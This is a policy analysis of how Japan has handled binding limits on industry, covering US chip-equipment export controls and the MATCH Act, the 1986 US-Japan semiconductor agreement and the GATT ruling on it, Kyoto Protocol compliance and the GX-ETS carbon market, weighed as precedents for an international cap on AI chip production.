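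The original text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026) would give American officials 60 days to list the equipment and factories covered and require them to begin talks with allied governments immediately. After 150 days, they would either certify that every allied supplier country had adopted the controls or give Congress a list of those that had not. The United States would then apply its own rules to equipment from the listed countries. Officials could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if an ally was taking "concrete, verifiable steps" to comply. If the president signed such a bill on 31 December 2026, Japan would have until 30 May 2027 to adopt the controls, or 28 August with the full extension.

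The United States could lift its controls for an ally that later adopted equivalent ones, but would restore them if the ally weakened its own. The law would expire after five years. It defines servicing broadly, to include installation, remote diagnosis, software updates, training and maintenance advice.

Industry and allied governments objected, and Baumgartner offered a narrower version within two weeks. Reuters' *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure* (2026) reports that the new version dropped a China-wide restriction on cryogenic etching machines, which Japan's Tokyo Electron and Lam Research make. Servicing would still need a licence, but officials would no longer have to refuse one. The bill would still stop foreign companies from selling to the factories of SMIC, YMTC and CXMT, three leading Chinese chipmakers, where Washington already bars American tools.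 It would also keep immersion lithography machines, an older type than EUV, out of China altogether. ASML dominates that market, but Japan's Nikon also makes such machines.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the MATCH Act, and senators introduced a similar bill with more emphasis on incentives for allies. In July the plan changed to attaching it to the annual defence bill, which Congress always passes (Office of Senator Banks, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). Semafor reported in August that the White House opposed it and two related chip bills. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, writes that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed. Faisal's account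 relies partly on other outlets, but a Taiwanese news report, 葉 (2026), *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*, also says that Congress aimed to pass the defence bill before its holiday recess. As of 5 December the MATCH Act was close to becoming law.

Supporters of the bill argue that servicing chipmaking equipment helps China move towards independence. Chiu (2026), in *Washington’s Overlooked Leverage Over China’s Chip Ambitions*, writes that China's own immersion lithography machines are not ready for production and that continued allied and American servicing speeds their progress. He also thinks existing American rules offer a response. If so, Washington could press Japan even if Congress failed to act.

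According to ChinaTalk, a ban would probably not stop Chinese production, because Tokyo Electron and ASML mostly hire local engineers, who could keep repairing the machines for another employer. Chinese toolmakers are far behind in lithography but at or near the frontier in etching and deposition. Tokyo Electron's main products include etching and deposition machines. A Chinese factory that lost Japanese etching machines could therefore switch to a Chinese supplier, perhaps permanently, but it would have no replacement for Dutch lithography machines.

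### The allies' answer

Dutch prime minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise" in early December, a week after his foreign minister said in Beijing that the Netherlands must make its own decisions on export controls. *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026), from People's Daily Online, reports both statements. That outlet belongs to the Chinese state, which gains from a quarrel among the allies, but 葉 describes similar objections from the Dutch government and the EU. A senior European official told reporters that the White House had answered the complaints by calling the bill an initiative of Congress alone.

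葉 mentions Japan only as the home of Tokyo Electron, Nikon and Canon, which face the same pressure as ASML, and quotes no Japanese minister. Tokyo may still oppose the bill. In 2023 the Japanese government negotiated in private and then presented the result as its own policy, and it may be doing so again. It may also have left the Dutch to object for both countries, since any concession to ASML on servicing would also help Tokyo Electron.

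The Netherlands followed Japan into the non-binding Pax Silica declaration in June 2026 (Martindale, 2026, *US Secures Netherlands for Pax Silica Alliance in key win*), but the dispute over the MATCH Act continued. The Act would involve more than signing a declaration, since the changes in Japanese licensing would cost companies money.

### Chinese retaliation

China has responded to foreign chip controls by restricting exports of materials that other countries need. In July 2023, three weeks before Japan's rule took effect, it announced that it would require licences to export gallium and germanium, metals that chipmakers use in specialised components. Japan was a large buyer, but the measure applied to every country and was aimed at least as much at the United States as at Japan.

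In September 2026 China introduced controls that would limit sales of a key chipmaking chemical from Japan alone. ABC News' *Japan protests as China slaps new measures against exports* (2026) reports that Tokyo protested. The Taiwanese broadcaster SETN's *日本抗議中國限制二氯矽烷進口 憂影響日企* identifies the chemical as dichlorosilane, a gas used to deposit silicon films. Chinese importers of the Japanese product must pay cash deposits of up to 99.2% while the authorities investigate whether Japanese companies, including Shin-Etsu Chemical, are selling it too cheaply. Minoru Kihara, the chief cabinet secretary, said that Japan would respond appropriately.

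The investigation was probably not simply a response to the export controls. China opened it in January 2026, more than two years after Japan began requiring licenses to export the 23 items, but only two months after Takaichi angered Beijing with remarks about Taiwan. Still, it shows that Chinese officials can hurt Japanese chip suppliers when relations are bad.

Fear of retaliation could push Japan toward or away from a cap on AI chip output. A cap imposed by the United States and its allies would expose Japan to Chinese reprisals, as export controls do. But Scher and colleagues' draft agreement would include both China and the United States as founding members. China would then have no reason to punish Japan for joining, and Japan's two most important trading partners might object if it stayed out.

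### What the controls have cost

The controls at first increased Japanese sales to China, because Chinese factories bought equipment early. Wang (2026), in *China's chip-equipment push starts to weigh on Japanese suppliers*, reports that five major Japanese toolmakers' combined sales to China later fell, by 12% in the year to March 2026. The reported cause is China's effort to build its own equipment industry. Export licensing may have contributed, since buyers who cannot count on future deliveries have reason to look for domestic suppliers, but the sales figure doesn't isolate its effect.

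Sales elsewhere have made up for the loss. TechNews' *日本晶片設備銷售續旺、創歷史次高* (2026) reports that Japan's total sales of chipmaking equipment passed 500 billion yen in June 2026, the second-highest monthly figure on record, after the fastest growth in 16 months. Much of the growth presumably comes from factories expanding to meet AI demand.

The growth in sales outside China matters more for the comparison with a cap on AI chip output than the decline in China does. The Japanese government could restrict its companies' sales to China because their sales elsewhere were growing. A cap would limit that growth. The companies would lose the sales that had made the export controls bearable, and they would presumably lobby much harder against a cap.

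### Destinations and totals

Japan's export controls fit parts of all three rival explanations from the first section. The alliance explains why the government acted in 2023, but not why it stopped where it did. Commercial interest explains that better, since Japan left out servicing, a regular source of income from China, and chose to judge applications case by case. There is also some support for the idea that Japan accepts limits when its competitors face them, because American companies were already under stricter rules than Japan adopted and the Dutch were preparing their own. But the government has therefore never had to ask Japanese toolmakers to accept stricter limits than their American competitors, so the case cannot show whether it would.

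A cap would differ from the 2023 rule in several respects:

- **Customers.** The rule makes it easy to sell to Taiwan, South Korea and the United States. A cap would reduce demand from those customers too.
- **Purpose.** The American controls that Japan joined are meant to keep the United States and its allies ahead of China in chips and AI. Supporters of a cap want to slow everyone down, including the allies, so Japan could not present it as protecting a lead.
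- **Discretion.** METI decides each application and can grant more licences when relations with Beijing improve. Under an agreed quota, it would have to answer to other governments for the total.
- **Leaks.** After Japan restricted chemicals for South Korea in 2019, Japanese companies moved production to their South Korean subsidiaries, according to a World Bank analysis that CSIS cites. The move was legal. Companies could escape a national production quota in the same way unless the countries where they built new plants had quotas too.

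The 2023 case suggests only that Japan will put binding rules on chip hardware when its main ally asks, as long as the most profitable markets stay open. A cap would close off part of those markets, and nothing in Japan's record on export controls shows that it would accept that.

Export licensing would still help Japan carry out a cap if it agreed to one. METI already has technical definitions of the relevant machines, officials who can apply them, and records of who bought which machine. The register of chipmaking inputs that Al Ramiah and colleagues propose would need all three. But these records contain little information about machines that stay in Japan, where an agreement would also require data on how many chips a factory produced.

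### Whether Japan would need a new law

METI could use the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act to enforce a large share of Japan's obligations under a cap, because most of them would concern exported machines and materials. The Act lets METI require approval for exports when necessary to carry out a treaty or protect security. If Japan joined an agreement like the November 2025 draft, METI could probably hold a test machine bound for South Korea until the agreement's council had approved the sale. The ministry would need new cabinet orders and ordinances, as in 2023, but no new statute.

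The Act, however, gives the government no power to limit how many chips a factory in Japan makes, or to stop Tokyo Electron from selling a machine to Rapidus in Hokkaido. Ministers could not create these powers by cabinet order, because such an order cannot impose duties or restrict rights unless a statute authorises it. The Economic Security Promotion Act of 2022 would not help either, because it was written to increase the supply of critical goods, including chips, mainly through subsidies.

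METI could instead use administrative guidance to ask chipmakers to limit their output voluntarily. But competitors that cut production together may be running an illegal cartel, even if officials encourage them. In 1980 the Tokyo High Court found that Japan's oil refiners had broken competition law by limiting output together, even though METI's predecessor, MITI, had guided them. It acquitted the defendants only because they had not realised that their conduct was illegal. Informal guidance would also give an international body nothing to enforce.

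A cap on production inside Japan would therefore need a new law, and Japan has passed comparable ones. In 1988, within a year of the signing of the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, parliament passed a law to carry out the treaty. The law created a binding production quota, under which manufacturers needed permission for the quantity they produced each year from MITI, the predecessor of the ministry that would run a chip quota. In 1995 parliament passed a law to implement the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which companies need permission to make the most dangerous chemicals and international inspectors can visit Japanese plants. Japan's absence from the September Call in 2026 raised the question of whether it objects to outside verification, but it has accepted such verification in its chemical industry for three decades.

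Neither law proves that a chip quota would pass as easily. Ozone-depleting chemicals were a small part of the chemical industry, manufacturers were developing substitutes, and the protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Chips have no substitute, and the government is spending heavily to make more of them. But the two laws show that the legal obstacle is modest. A cabinet with a majority in parliament and a treaty it wanted to keep could pass the necessary law in months, and the AI Promotion Act took three months.

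## The 1986 semiconductor agreement with the United States

Japan has already restrained its chip industry under an agreement with the United States. In early 1987 the trade ministry, MITI, asked the country's chipmakers to produce almost a third less than they had at the end of 1986. No law required them to comply, and the agreement itself set no limit on production. Unlike the export controls of 2023, these cuts limited how many chips companies made, although the conditions were very different from those of a cap on AI chips.

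### The dispute over memory chips

The dispute concerned two kinds of memory chip, DRAMs, which hold a computer's working data, and EPROMs, which store programs that users can erase and rewrite. Today's high-bandwidth memory consists of stacked DRAMs. One company's DRAM can replace another's, so producers compete mainly on price. Irwin (1996), in *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry*, reports that Japanese companies' share of the world DRAM market rose from under 30% in 1978 to 75% in 1986, while the American share fell from 70% to 20%. Irwin worked for the president's Council of Economic Advisers during the dispute and openly criticizes the agreement that ended it.

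In 1985 demand for computers slowed and memory prices collapsed. The price of a 64-kilobit DRAM fell from about $3.00 in early 1984 to $0.75 by mid-1985. Of the American companies that sold DRAMs on the open market, only Texas Instruments and Micron stayed in the business. They and others accused Japanese producers of dumping, which means selling abroad below cost or below the price at home. Irwin doubts that imports caused the slump, because Japanese companies were losing money too and their share of American DRAM purchases had fallen since 1983.

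The American industry association also complained that Japan's market was closed. In June 1985 it petitioned the government under Section 301 of the Trade Act, which allows Washington to retaliate against unfair foreign practices. Several chipmakers filed dumping complaints, and the Commerce Department opened a case of its own. The department's preliminary findings implied duties of up to 188% on EPROMs and 109% on the newer DRAMs. In May 1986 the House of Representatives voted 408 to 5 for action if the talks with Japan failed. The two governments settled on 30 July, a day before the deadline, and signed the agreement on 2 September.

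### What Japan promised

MITI first offered to set a minimum price for chips sold to the United States. The Americans refused, because Japanese companies could have kept selling cheaply everywhere else. The final five-year agreement therefore covered three things.

For exports to the United States, each Japanese company would report its sales and costs to the Commerce Department, which would set a minimum price for that company every quarter. The Japanese government would also monitor costs and prices and take "appropriate actions" against sales below the minimum.

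Japan's promise about other markets was vaguer. It would "monitor, as appropriate" the costs and prices of its companies' exports to prevent dumping. The US government took this as a duty to stop cheap sales, but MITI later denied that Japan had any such duty.

Japan would also encourage its companies to buy foreign chips. In a secret side letter, the government recognised the American industry's "expectation" that foreign companies would win slightly more than 20% of the Japanese market within five years, and said it considered this achievable. Foreign companies' share at the time was about 8.5%.

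None of this fixed how many chips Japan could make. The closest term to a limit was that both governments were to avoid policies that would stimulate "inordinate increases in semi-conductor production capacity", as summarised in GATT's *Japan* (1988), a panel report under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which then governed world trade. Neither government put a number on this.

### How MITI carried it out

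Japan had promised a result, higher prices, that MITI had no legal power to order. It could raise prices abroad only by getting companies to sell less, so it combined requests with the few legal powers it had:

1. In September 1986 MITI's minister and the head of its machinery and information bureau met producers and exporters and asked them not to dump. They repeated the request in March and May 1987.
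2. In November 1986 MITI began to check prices through its export licensing system, which existed to keep sensitive technology from communist countries. An exporter who failed to report prices, or lied about them, risked six months in prison or a fine of 200,000 yen. Selling cheaply was not an offence.
3. In January 1987 it lowered the value above which a shipment needed a licence from 1 million yen to 50,000 yen, because exporters were splitting contracts to escape the check. Applications almost doubled, and some took months.
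4. Each quarter it surveyed chipmakers and their customers, discussed the results with a committee of both, and published a forecast of supply and demand. It told manufacturers that it expected their production to follow the forecast.
5. In February 1987 it revised the forecast and asked companies to cut first-quarter production to 23% below the level of the last quarter of 1986. In March it asked for a second-quarter level 32% below the same baseline.

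A company that complied in full would have made 77 chips in the first quarter and 68 in the second for every 100 it had made at the end of 1986. Over the half-year, that is 27.5% fewer than if it had kept production steady.

These percentages come from a position paper that Japan gave the United States in April 1987. Japan was then trying to avoid American tariffs, which gave it a reason to make the cuts sound large. Irwin mentions only a February request to cut output by 10% in order to raise DRAM prices. The two sources may use different baselines or cover different products. Both describe what MITI asked for, and actual output may have fallen by less.

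MITI used a published forecast to tell the whole industry what total output it wanted, and left each company to work out its share. It did not give each company a quota because a joint cut could have been an illegal cartel, as the oil refiners had learned in 1980.

At first many companies ignored the agreement. Traders bought cheap chips in Japan and resold them in other Asian markets, and some smuggled them into the United States by car from Canada or Mexico. The Japanese subsidiary of Texas Instruments was reportedly among the least cooperative producers. Each company stood to gain by selling more while its rivals held back, as in any cartel. Japan later told the GATT panel that monitoring helped because it reduced companies' suspicion that others were cheating. Verification would serve the same purpose in an international cap on AI chips.

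At the end of January 1987 Washington gave Japan 60 days to show that it was enforcing the agreement. On 17 April President Reagan imposed 100% tariffs on $300 million worth of Japanese laptops, desktop computers, televisions and power tools. American officials attributed $135 million of this to dumping in other countries and $165 million to the lack of progress on foreign companies' share of the Japanese market. They chose products made by the big chipmakers, including NEC, Toshiba and Hitachi.

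The companies then followed MITI more closely. Washington lifted the tariffs related to dumping in two steps, in June and November 1987, but kept the rest until 1991. According to Irwin, some MITI officials were reportedly pleased by the tariffs, which showed companies what could happen if they ignored the ministry. MITI's requests therefore worked best once they were backed by American sanctions.

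### Prices, and who gained

Memory prices rose in several countries after the agreement.

| Market | Chip | Before | After | Source of figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong | 64-kilobit DRAM | $0.50–0.65 (July 1986) | $0.70–0.90 (July 1987) | Hong Kong, in GATT |
| Singapore | DRAMs | $1.80 (before the agreement) | $2.70 or more (by the panel's hearings) | Singapore, in GATT |
| United States | 256-kilobit DRAM | About $2.20 (end of 1986) | $3.50 (end of 1988) | Irwin |

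Hong Kong and Singapore were complaining about the agreement, so they had reason to blame it for the whole increase. The panel found only "some evidence" that Japanese export prices had risen after the measures. Irwin attributes the 1988 jump mainly to a boom in computer sales, but thinks MITI's cuts contributed by discouraging investment in new capacity. Evidence from EPROMs, which the agreement also covered, supports the view that the cuts had a limited role, since Japan could move the world price only where it supplied most of the chips. American companies still made EPROMs in quantity, Japanese companies had a smaller share of the market, and the price did not jump.

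The companies that MITI had restrained benefited most. Market analysts cited by Irwin estimated that Japanese producers earned $1.2 billion from one-megabit DRAMs in 1988. *The impact of the 1986 US-Japan semiconductor agreement* (Baldwin 1994) finds that the price floor guaranteed above-normal profits to memory producers, about 90% of which were Japanese. Japanese computer makers also benefited, because the floor did not apply in Japan and their foreign rivals paid more for memory.

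Producers outside the agreement also gained. Texas Instruments and Micron earned more, and higher prices helped Samsung, Goldstar and Hyundai of South Korea enter the market faster. American computer makers lost the most. Irwin cites an estimate that American buyers lost $1.2 billion, while American chipmakers gained $260 million and foreign ones gained $835 million. In 1989 IBM, Hewlett-Packard and Tandem formed a group to oppose the price rules, and the two governments dropped the rules when they renewed the agreement in 1991.

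The cuts may also have taught Japanese companies to restrain themselves. Flamm (1993) observes in *Semiconductor Dependency and Strategic Trade Policy* that before 1986 they seem to have jointly limited output or exports only after officials and politicians had responded to trade friction. From 1989 MITI intervened less, but American DRAM prices stayed well above the official minimum. Irwin sees some evidence of tacit collusion in this.

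### The GATT panel's ruling

The European Community complained to GATT in October 1986 that Japan was restricting exports to Europe in order to raise prices there. Article XI of GATT barred governments from restricting exports through quotas, licences "or other measures", except for duties and other charges. Japan replied that its requests to companies were not binding and that the companies avoided dumping in their own interest. It told the GATT panel that Japanese society was "not so feudalistic" that companies would readily obey a request.

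The Europeans objected that this would favour governments that prefer guidance to law, because such governments could restrict trade as much as they liked without putting the restrictions in writing.

The panel decided mostly for the Europeans in March 1988. It began with the wording of Article XI, which refers to "measures", not laws. It also found a precedent in a dispute over farm imports, in which Japan had argued that its informal guidance counted as government action because a measure did not have to be mandatory if it was effective.

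The panel recognised that governments make many requests that companies can ignore. It therefore proposed two tests for deciding when a request amounts to a restriction:

- There must be reasonable grounds to believe that companies have sufficient incentives to comply.
- The restriction must depend essentially on what the government does.

The measures met the first test because, by April 1987 at the latest, every producer knew that Japan had made a commitment to the United States and would suffer if it failed to keep it. Producers also knew that MITI had enough data on costs and prices to identify anyone who sold too cheaply.

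For the second test, the panel looked at September 1986 to January 1987, when MITI was applying less pressure and companies kept making and selling more than it wanted. Their own interest therefore could not explain the later restraint. The panel also concluded that MITI had used the forecasts to help bring production down. It found that the system differed from formal export control in "form rather than substance".

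The panel also condemned licence delays of up to three months, but rejected the claim that Japan's efforts to open its market favoured American companies. GATT's council adopted the report on 4 May 1988 (Raghavan, 1988, *Semi-Conductor Panel Report Adopted, But*). Japan gave way on the monitoring by agreeing to collect price data only after chips had been exported, so the check could no longer delay a shipment (Raghavan, 1989, *Japan Modifies Microchip Export Monitoring*).

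The panel's tests also help separate two kinds of voluntary rule in Japan. Today's AI guidelines would probably fail the first test, since companies have refused to cooperate under the AI Promotion Act and faced no penalty. MITI's 1987 requests were backed by a foreign commitment, detailed company data and the threat of tariffs. Japan calls both voluntary, but a company could safely ignore only the AI guidelines. A government that prefers guidance to law may therefore still limit production, and might call the limit voluntary.

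### When foreign pressure works on Japan

*Gaiatsu* is the Japanese word for foreign pressure. The Diplomat's *The 2-Level Game in Japan’s Agriculture Trade Negotiations* (2023) defines it as using international influence to bring about change at home. The idea fits the political scientist Robert Putnam's theory of "two-level games", in which a negotiator bargains with foreign governments and domestic groups at once. A minister who wants a reform can blame foreign pressure for it, and a foreign government can look for allies inside the country it is pressing.

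Leonard Schoppa, another political scientist, studied a set of American demands for economic reform to find out why pressure on Japan sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. His paper *Two-level games and bargaining outcomes* (1993) identifies two ways pressure can change a decision. It can bring new people into a decision that a small group used to make, which works best when people outside the group already sympathise with the demand. It can also offer a solution to a problem the country already recognises.

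The second mechanism fits the production cuts better. MITI already believed that Japan's chipmakers were producing too much and competing too fiercely, and Irwin writes that it saw the cuts as a step towards a cartel to manage the recession. American pressure gave it an opportunity to act. The first mechanism fits poorly because the ministry and about ten companies arranged the cuts among themselves. Japanese chip buyers, the main potential opponents, had little reason to object while chips stayed cheap at home.

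Schoppa's later article, *The Social Context in Coercive International Bargaining* (1999), added three conditions about the relationship between the two countries. Pressure works better when the weaker side accepts that it is the junior partner, when the threats follow rules that both sides regard as legitimate, and when each trusts the other to keep to the terms.

All three conditions were present to some degree in 1986. Japan depended on the United States for its defence, and many senior Japanese officials had begun their careers during the American occupation. The losing country could block a GATT ruling, so GATT could not reliably settle disputes, which gave Washington an excuse to use its own trade law. The two governments had also generally kept to the terms of earlier agreements.

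The agreement damaged the third condition. Japanese officials thought they had acknowledged a hope that foreign companies would win 20% of the market. The Americans treated the figure as a commitment and punished Japan in 1987 for moving too slowly. The foreign share did reach 20.2% in late 1992. But by 1994, when the United States wanted a similar government pledge based on private companies' plans to buy car parts, Japanese negotiators had resolved that they would "never again" put numbers in a trade agreement. The Clinton administration threatened tariffs on $6 billion of luxury cars in 1995 and still did not get its targets.

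Schoppa argues that the end of the Cold War, the stronger dispute system of the World Trade Organization (WTO), and a new generation of officials also weakened American pressure. These changes came at about the same time, so it is hard to tell how much the chip agreement mattered by itself. He has only a few cases from the Clinton years, but he compares them with earlier demands of the same type and finds that results worsened in every category.

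Some of these conditions have changed again. Japan relies on American protection against China, and the WTO has been unable to hear appeals since 2019 because Washington refused to approve new judges. The equipment controls of 2023 show that Japan still responds to American requests, at least over security. By Schoppa's reasoning, a cap on chip output that Japan helped negotiate would have a better chance than one Washington demanded under threat of tariffs.

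### How well the case compares with a cap on AI chips

The 1986 agreement is the best evidence that Japan could restrain chip production under an international agreement. Within five months of signing, Japan asked for deep production cuts without passing a new law. Its companies gave detailed cost and sales data to a foreign government, which suggests Japan is less likely to object to outside verification in general. Japan also told Washington that it had gone "above and beyond its obligations".

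The 1986 agreement weakens the claim that Japan accepts limits only when its competitors face them. MITI asked Japanese companies to cut output while American and South Korean producers remained free to expand. Japan's alliance with the United States and its dependence on American customers better explain why it accepted. But by the early 1990s Samsung had overtaken Toshiba as the largest DRAM maker, which gave Japan a reason to insist on equal treatment next time. A Japanese minister asked to accept a cap on AI chips would want to know what South Korea had agreed to.

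Several differences make the case a poor guide to how Japan would respond to limits on AI chips now. The pressure came from one ally in a trade dispute, and Japan could end the tariffs by satisfying that ally. The purpose was to raise prices, not to limit computing power. MITI requested the cuts quarter by quarter and could relax them when demand recovered, while a cap on AI chips might last for many years.

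The gains would also be distributed differently. In 1987 Japan made most of the world's DRAMs, so its companies profited from scarcity, whereas the profits from a cap on AI chips would go mainly to producers in Taiwan and South Korea. Japan's toolmakers would be in the position of American toolmakers in 1985, who publicly opposed American chipmakers' petition because they depended on orders from expanding Japanese factories.

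Administrative guidance might also work less well on today's companies. MITI dealt with about ten large domestic companies it knew well, and an American subsidiary was among the hardest to persuade. A ministry that relied on requests now would also have to persuade Micron, which has a factory in Hiroshima.

Memories of the agreement could make Japan more reluctant to accept a cap. Many people in Japan associate it with the later decline of the country's chip industry, which the government is now trying to reverse through Rapidus. The Tokyo-based Institute of Geoeconomics' *Looking back 20 years to learn lessons from the U.S.-Japan chip war* concludes that the export agreements were not what shifted the balance towards the United States. Irwin's account supports this, since the market for memory chips grew more slowly while American companies prospered in microprocessors. But a politician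 who opposed a cap could cite the agreement to argue that foreign limits made Japan lose its lead.

Japanese negotiators would probably also be wary about a cap's wording. The dispute over the 20% figure arose because the two governments had signed a number without agreeing whether it was a forecast or a promise. A published quota, with agreed rules for counting chips and judging a breach, would avoid that dispute.

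## The Kyoto Protocol and Japan's emissions limits

MITI's 1987 requests had no legal force, but ten years later Japan accepted a binding five-year limit on its greenhouse gas emissions in the Kyoto Protocol. Japan met the limit and then refused to take on another. Its reasons for refusing show most clearly what it wants from other countries before it accepts a binding quantity limit.

### A target of 6%

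In December 1997 Japan hosted the UN conference that adopted the Kyoto Protocol. The Protocol set limits for industrialised countries only, so China had none. Japan had to keep its average emissions in 2008–2012 at 6% below their base-year level, which for carbon dioxide (CO2) meant 1990. The United States agreed to a 7% cut and the European Union to 8%. A country that exceeded its limit would have to make up the excess in the next period, plus 30% of that excess.

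The United States abandoned the Protocol in 2001, but Japan ratified it the following year. Neither the American alliance nor a demand for equal treatment explains this well, since Japan's main ally had left and several of its competitors had no emissions limit. Pride in a treaty named after a Japanese city probably played a part. Japan also got good terms. The Protocol could hardly take effect without Japan once the United States had left, and Japanese negotiators used this to win a generous allowance for carbon absorbed by the country's forests.

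### Industry's voluntary plan

The government took on a legal duty to limit emissions but did not divide it among companies. For industry, it relied on a plan run by Keidanren, Japan's main business federation. Keidanren called for voluntary action in 1996 and published the plan in 1997, before the Protocol was adopted. Under the plan, industries would "endeavor" to bring CO2 from manufacturing and energy production in fiscal 2010 below the 1990 level. Keidanren later changed the goal to a five-year average to match the Protocol.

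Each industry association chose its own target and whether to set it in total CO2, total energy use, or either of these per unit of output. Government committees reviewed the results every year, but an industry that missed its target broke no law.

Yasuji Komiyama, a METI official, defended the results in a 2015 presentation, *Japanese Industries' Voluntary approaches*. The plan covered about half of Japan's CO2 from energy. Of the 114 industries that set targets, 84 met them, and 38 had tightened theirs during the plan. Komiyama also listed the faults of the alternative, emissions trading, in which companies must hold a permit for each tonne they emit and can buy and sell permits. He said that governments found it hard to share out permits fairly, that prices were unstable, and that companies might move production abroad. He conceded that nothing guaranteed companies would carry out a voluntary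 plan.

Environmental groups thought the plan too weak. Kiko Network objected in its *Fact sheet of the Keidanren Voluntary Action Plan* that industries had made no commitment to the government and had chosen their own metrics. Hirata, another critic, pointed out that the government wanted industry to cut emissions by 8.6%, while Keidanren promised only to hold them at the 1990 level.

Emissions from the sectors in Keidanren's plan averaged 12.1% below their 1990 level, a bigger cut than the government had wanted. It is unclear how much of this cut the plan caused. The environment ministry attributes the fall in industrial emissions mainly to lower production after the 2008 financial crisis. Efficiency improved too, but companies also save energy to save money.

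### How Japan met the target

Japan's actual emissions rose. The figures in the table are from *Japan's National Greenhouse Gas Emissions in Fiscal Year 2012* (Ministry of the Environment) and do not add up exactly because of rounding.

| | Million tonnes of CO2 equivalent a year | Share of base-year emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Base year | 1,261 | 100% |
| Limit for 2008–2012 | 1,186 | −6.0% |
| Actual emissions, 2008–2012 average | 1,278 | +1.4% |
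| Carbon absorbed by forests and urban planting | −49 | −3.9% |
| Credits bought by the government | −19 | −1.5% |
| Credits bought by power companies | −55 | −4.3% |
| Total counted against the limit | 1,156 | −8.4% |

The credits represented emissions cuts that other countries had made, often through projects in developing countries partly financed with Japanese money. The forest allowance covered almost two-thirds of the promised cut. Japan's forests absorbed more carbon than the Protocol let Japan count, so it claimed the maximum.

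Even after counting the carbon its forests absorbed, Japan would have exceeded its limit by about 43 million tonnes a year without credits. The government's purchases reduced the gap to about 24 million, and the power companies closed it with credits they had bought under their own voluntary target. The government could have bought more credits if the companies had not, but Japan still met a binding international limit partly through purchases that no law required.

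Emissions from offices, shops and homes, which Keidanren's plan barely touched, grew by more than 40% from 1990. The shutdown of nuclear reactors after the 2011 earthquake also made Japan burn more fossil fuel. *Japan's GHG Inventory with regard to First Commitment Period* (Sakai, 2016) reports a slightly better final result from a later inventory, 8.7% below the base year.

### Why Japan refused a second period

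Negotiators wanted a second set of targets to start in 2013. At the UN conference in Cancún in late 2010, Jun Arima, a METI official, said that Japan would not set a target under the Protocol "on any conditions or under any circumstances", according to Devex, a news site on international development. On 10 December the government formally told the UN climate secretariat that it did not intend to accept obligations for a second period (Sakaba, 2010, *UNFCCC's COP16 Ambassador Mr. Mitsuo Sakaba's Note to the Executive Secretary*). It confirmed this a year later.

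*Japan's position regarding the Kyoto Protocol* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, 2010) sets out the government's reasons. Countries with targets produced only 27% of the world's CO2 emissions. The United States and China produced 40% of emissions from energy but had no targets, so the ministry considered the Protocol "neither fair nor effective". It argued that renewing the Protocol would lock in this arrangement and remove the pressure for a better one. Japan asked instead for a new, legally binding agreement that included every major economy. The ministry also admitted that the United States and China were very unlikely to join one soon, so Japan did not expect its condition to be met for years.

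The ministry denied that business interests lay behind the decision, but industry had reason to welcome it. Keidanren had lobbied against an extension. An NPR report on LAist, from before the first period began, describes a feeling among business people that the Protocol was unfair to Japan and cites an estimate that buying enough credits would cost about $8 billion. A METI official delivered the refusal, which also suggests that industry's concerns counted, though it doesn't show how much.

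Climate campaigners thought Japan could have asked for a broader treaty without rejecting the existing one. Climate Action Network, an alliance of environmental groups, wrote that Japan's statement could damage trust and even wreck the negotiations. Developing countries saw new targets as a test of whether rich countries were serious, according to Third World Network, and some delegates thought Japan had signaled the end of the Protocol. They feared that poorer countries would never accept binding limits if rich countries abandoned them. Japan replied that there was no reason to expect the United States and China to follow.

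Later events supported each side in part. The second period went ahead without Japan, and the EU accounted for over 85% of the emissions it covered, according to the Swedish environmental group AirClim (2025). The second period did not lead the United States or China to accept binding targets, but the binding agreement Japan wanted never came. The Paris Agreement of 2015 covers nearly every country, but each sets its own target and has no legal duty to reach it. Japan, which joined, had already shown how easily a country can change a voluntary target. In 2013, with its reactors shut down, it replaced a pledge to cut emissions by 25% from the 1990 level with one that let them rise slightly above that level.

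Japan's current prime minister, Takaichi, made a similar argument in December 2025, telling parliament that climate change was an urgent problem for all humanity but that measures would not work unless the whole world cooperated (quoted in 中山 2026, *2026年度より開始する排出量取引制度について*, METI slides).

### From voluntary trading to a legal duty

At home, the government moved slowly towards compulsory limits. According to Climate Integrate (2026), a Japanese climate policy group, officials ran a trial of emissions trading in the 2000s that did not lead to a full scheme, and the government postponed another plan after 2009. Tokyo introduced its own cap in 2010, and neighbouring Saitama did the same in 2011.

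Japan's present emissions trading scheme, the GX-ETS (GX stands for "green transformation"), began in fiscal 2023 as a voluntary trial. More than 700 companies joined, set their own targets and faced no penalty for missing them. On 28 May 2025, parliament amended the GX Promotion Act to make the scheme compulsory from April 2026. It passed the AI Promotion Act, which has no penalties, on the same day.

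The duties apply to any company whose direct CO2 emissions averaged at least 100,000 tonnes a year over the previous three fiscal years. The government expects to cover 300 to 400 companies, which produce about 60% of Japan's greenhouse gas emissions. They include Nippon Steel, Toyota and the power producer JERA, according to Eco-Business' *Japan sets 2026 price band for carbon market*. Companies have to work out for themselves whether they are covered, because METI does not notify them (METI's *2026年度における排出量取引制度への対応について*, 2026). A leaflet, METI's *GX推進法に基づく排出量取引制度が開始します* (2026), sets out the first cycle:

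1. From 1 April 2026, the company measures its direct emissions.
2. By 30 September 2026, it notifies METI and submits a plan with its emissions targets for 2030 and the investments it will make to reach them.
3. By 30 September 2027, it reports its 2026 emissions, which a registered outside body has checked. METI then issues free allowances, each worth one tonne.
4. On 31 January 2028, it must hold enough allowances to cover its 2026 emissions, and METI cancels them.

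A company that falls short must pay 1.1 times the official ceiling price for every missing tonne. The ceiling is 4,300 yen (about $29) for fiscal 2026, and METI's advisory committee recommended raising it each year after that until 2030 by inflation plus three percentage points.

Suppose a steel company emits 500,000 tonnes and receives allowances for 470,000. It can buy the missing 30,000 from other companies, or use credits for cuts made elsewhere, which may cover up to 10% of its emissions. If market prices go too high, it can pay the government the ceiling price, a total of 129 million yen. If it does none of these things, it owes 142 million yen, so in effect it can emit as much as it likes if it pays.

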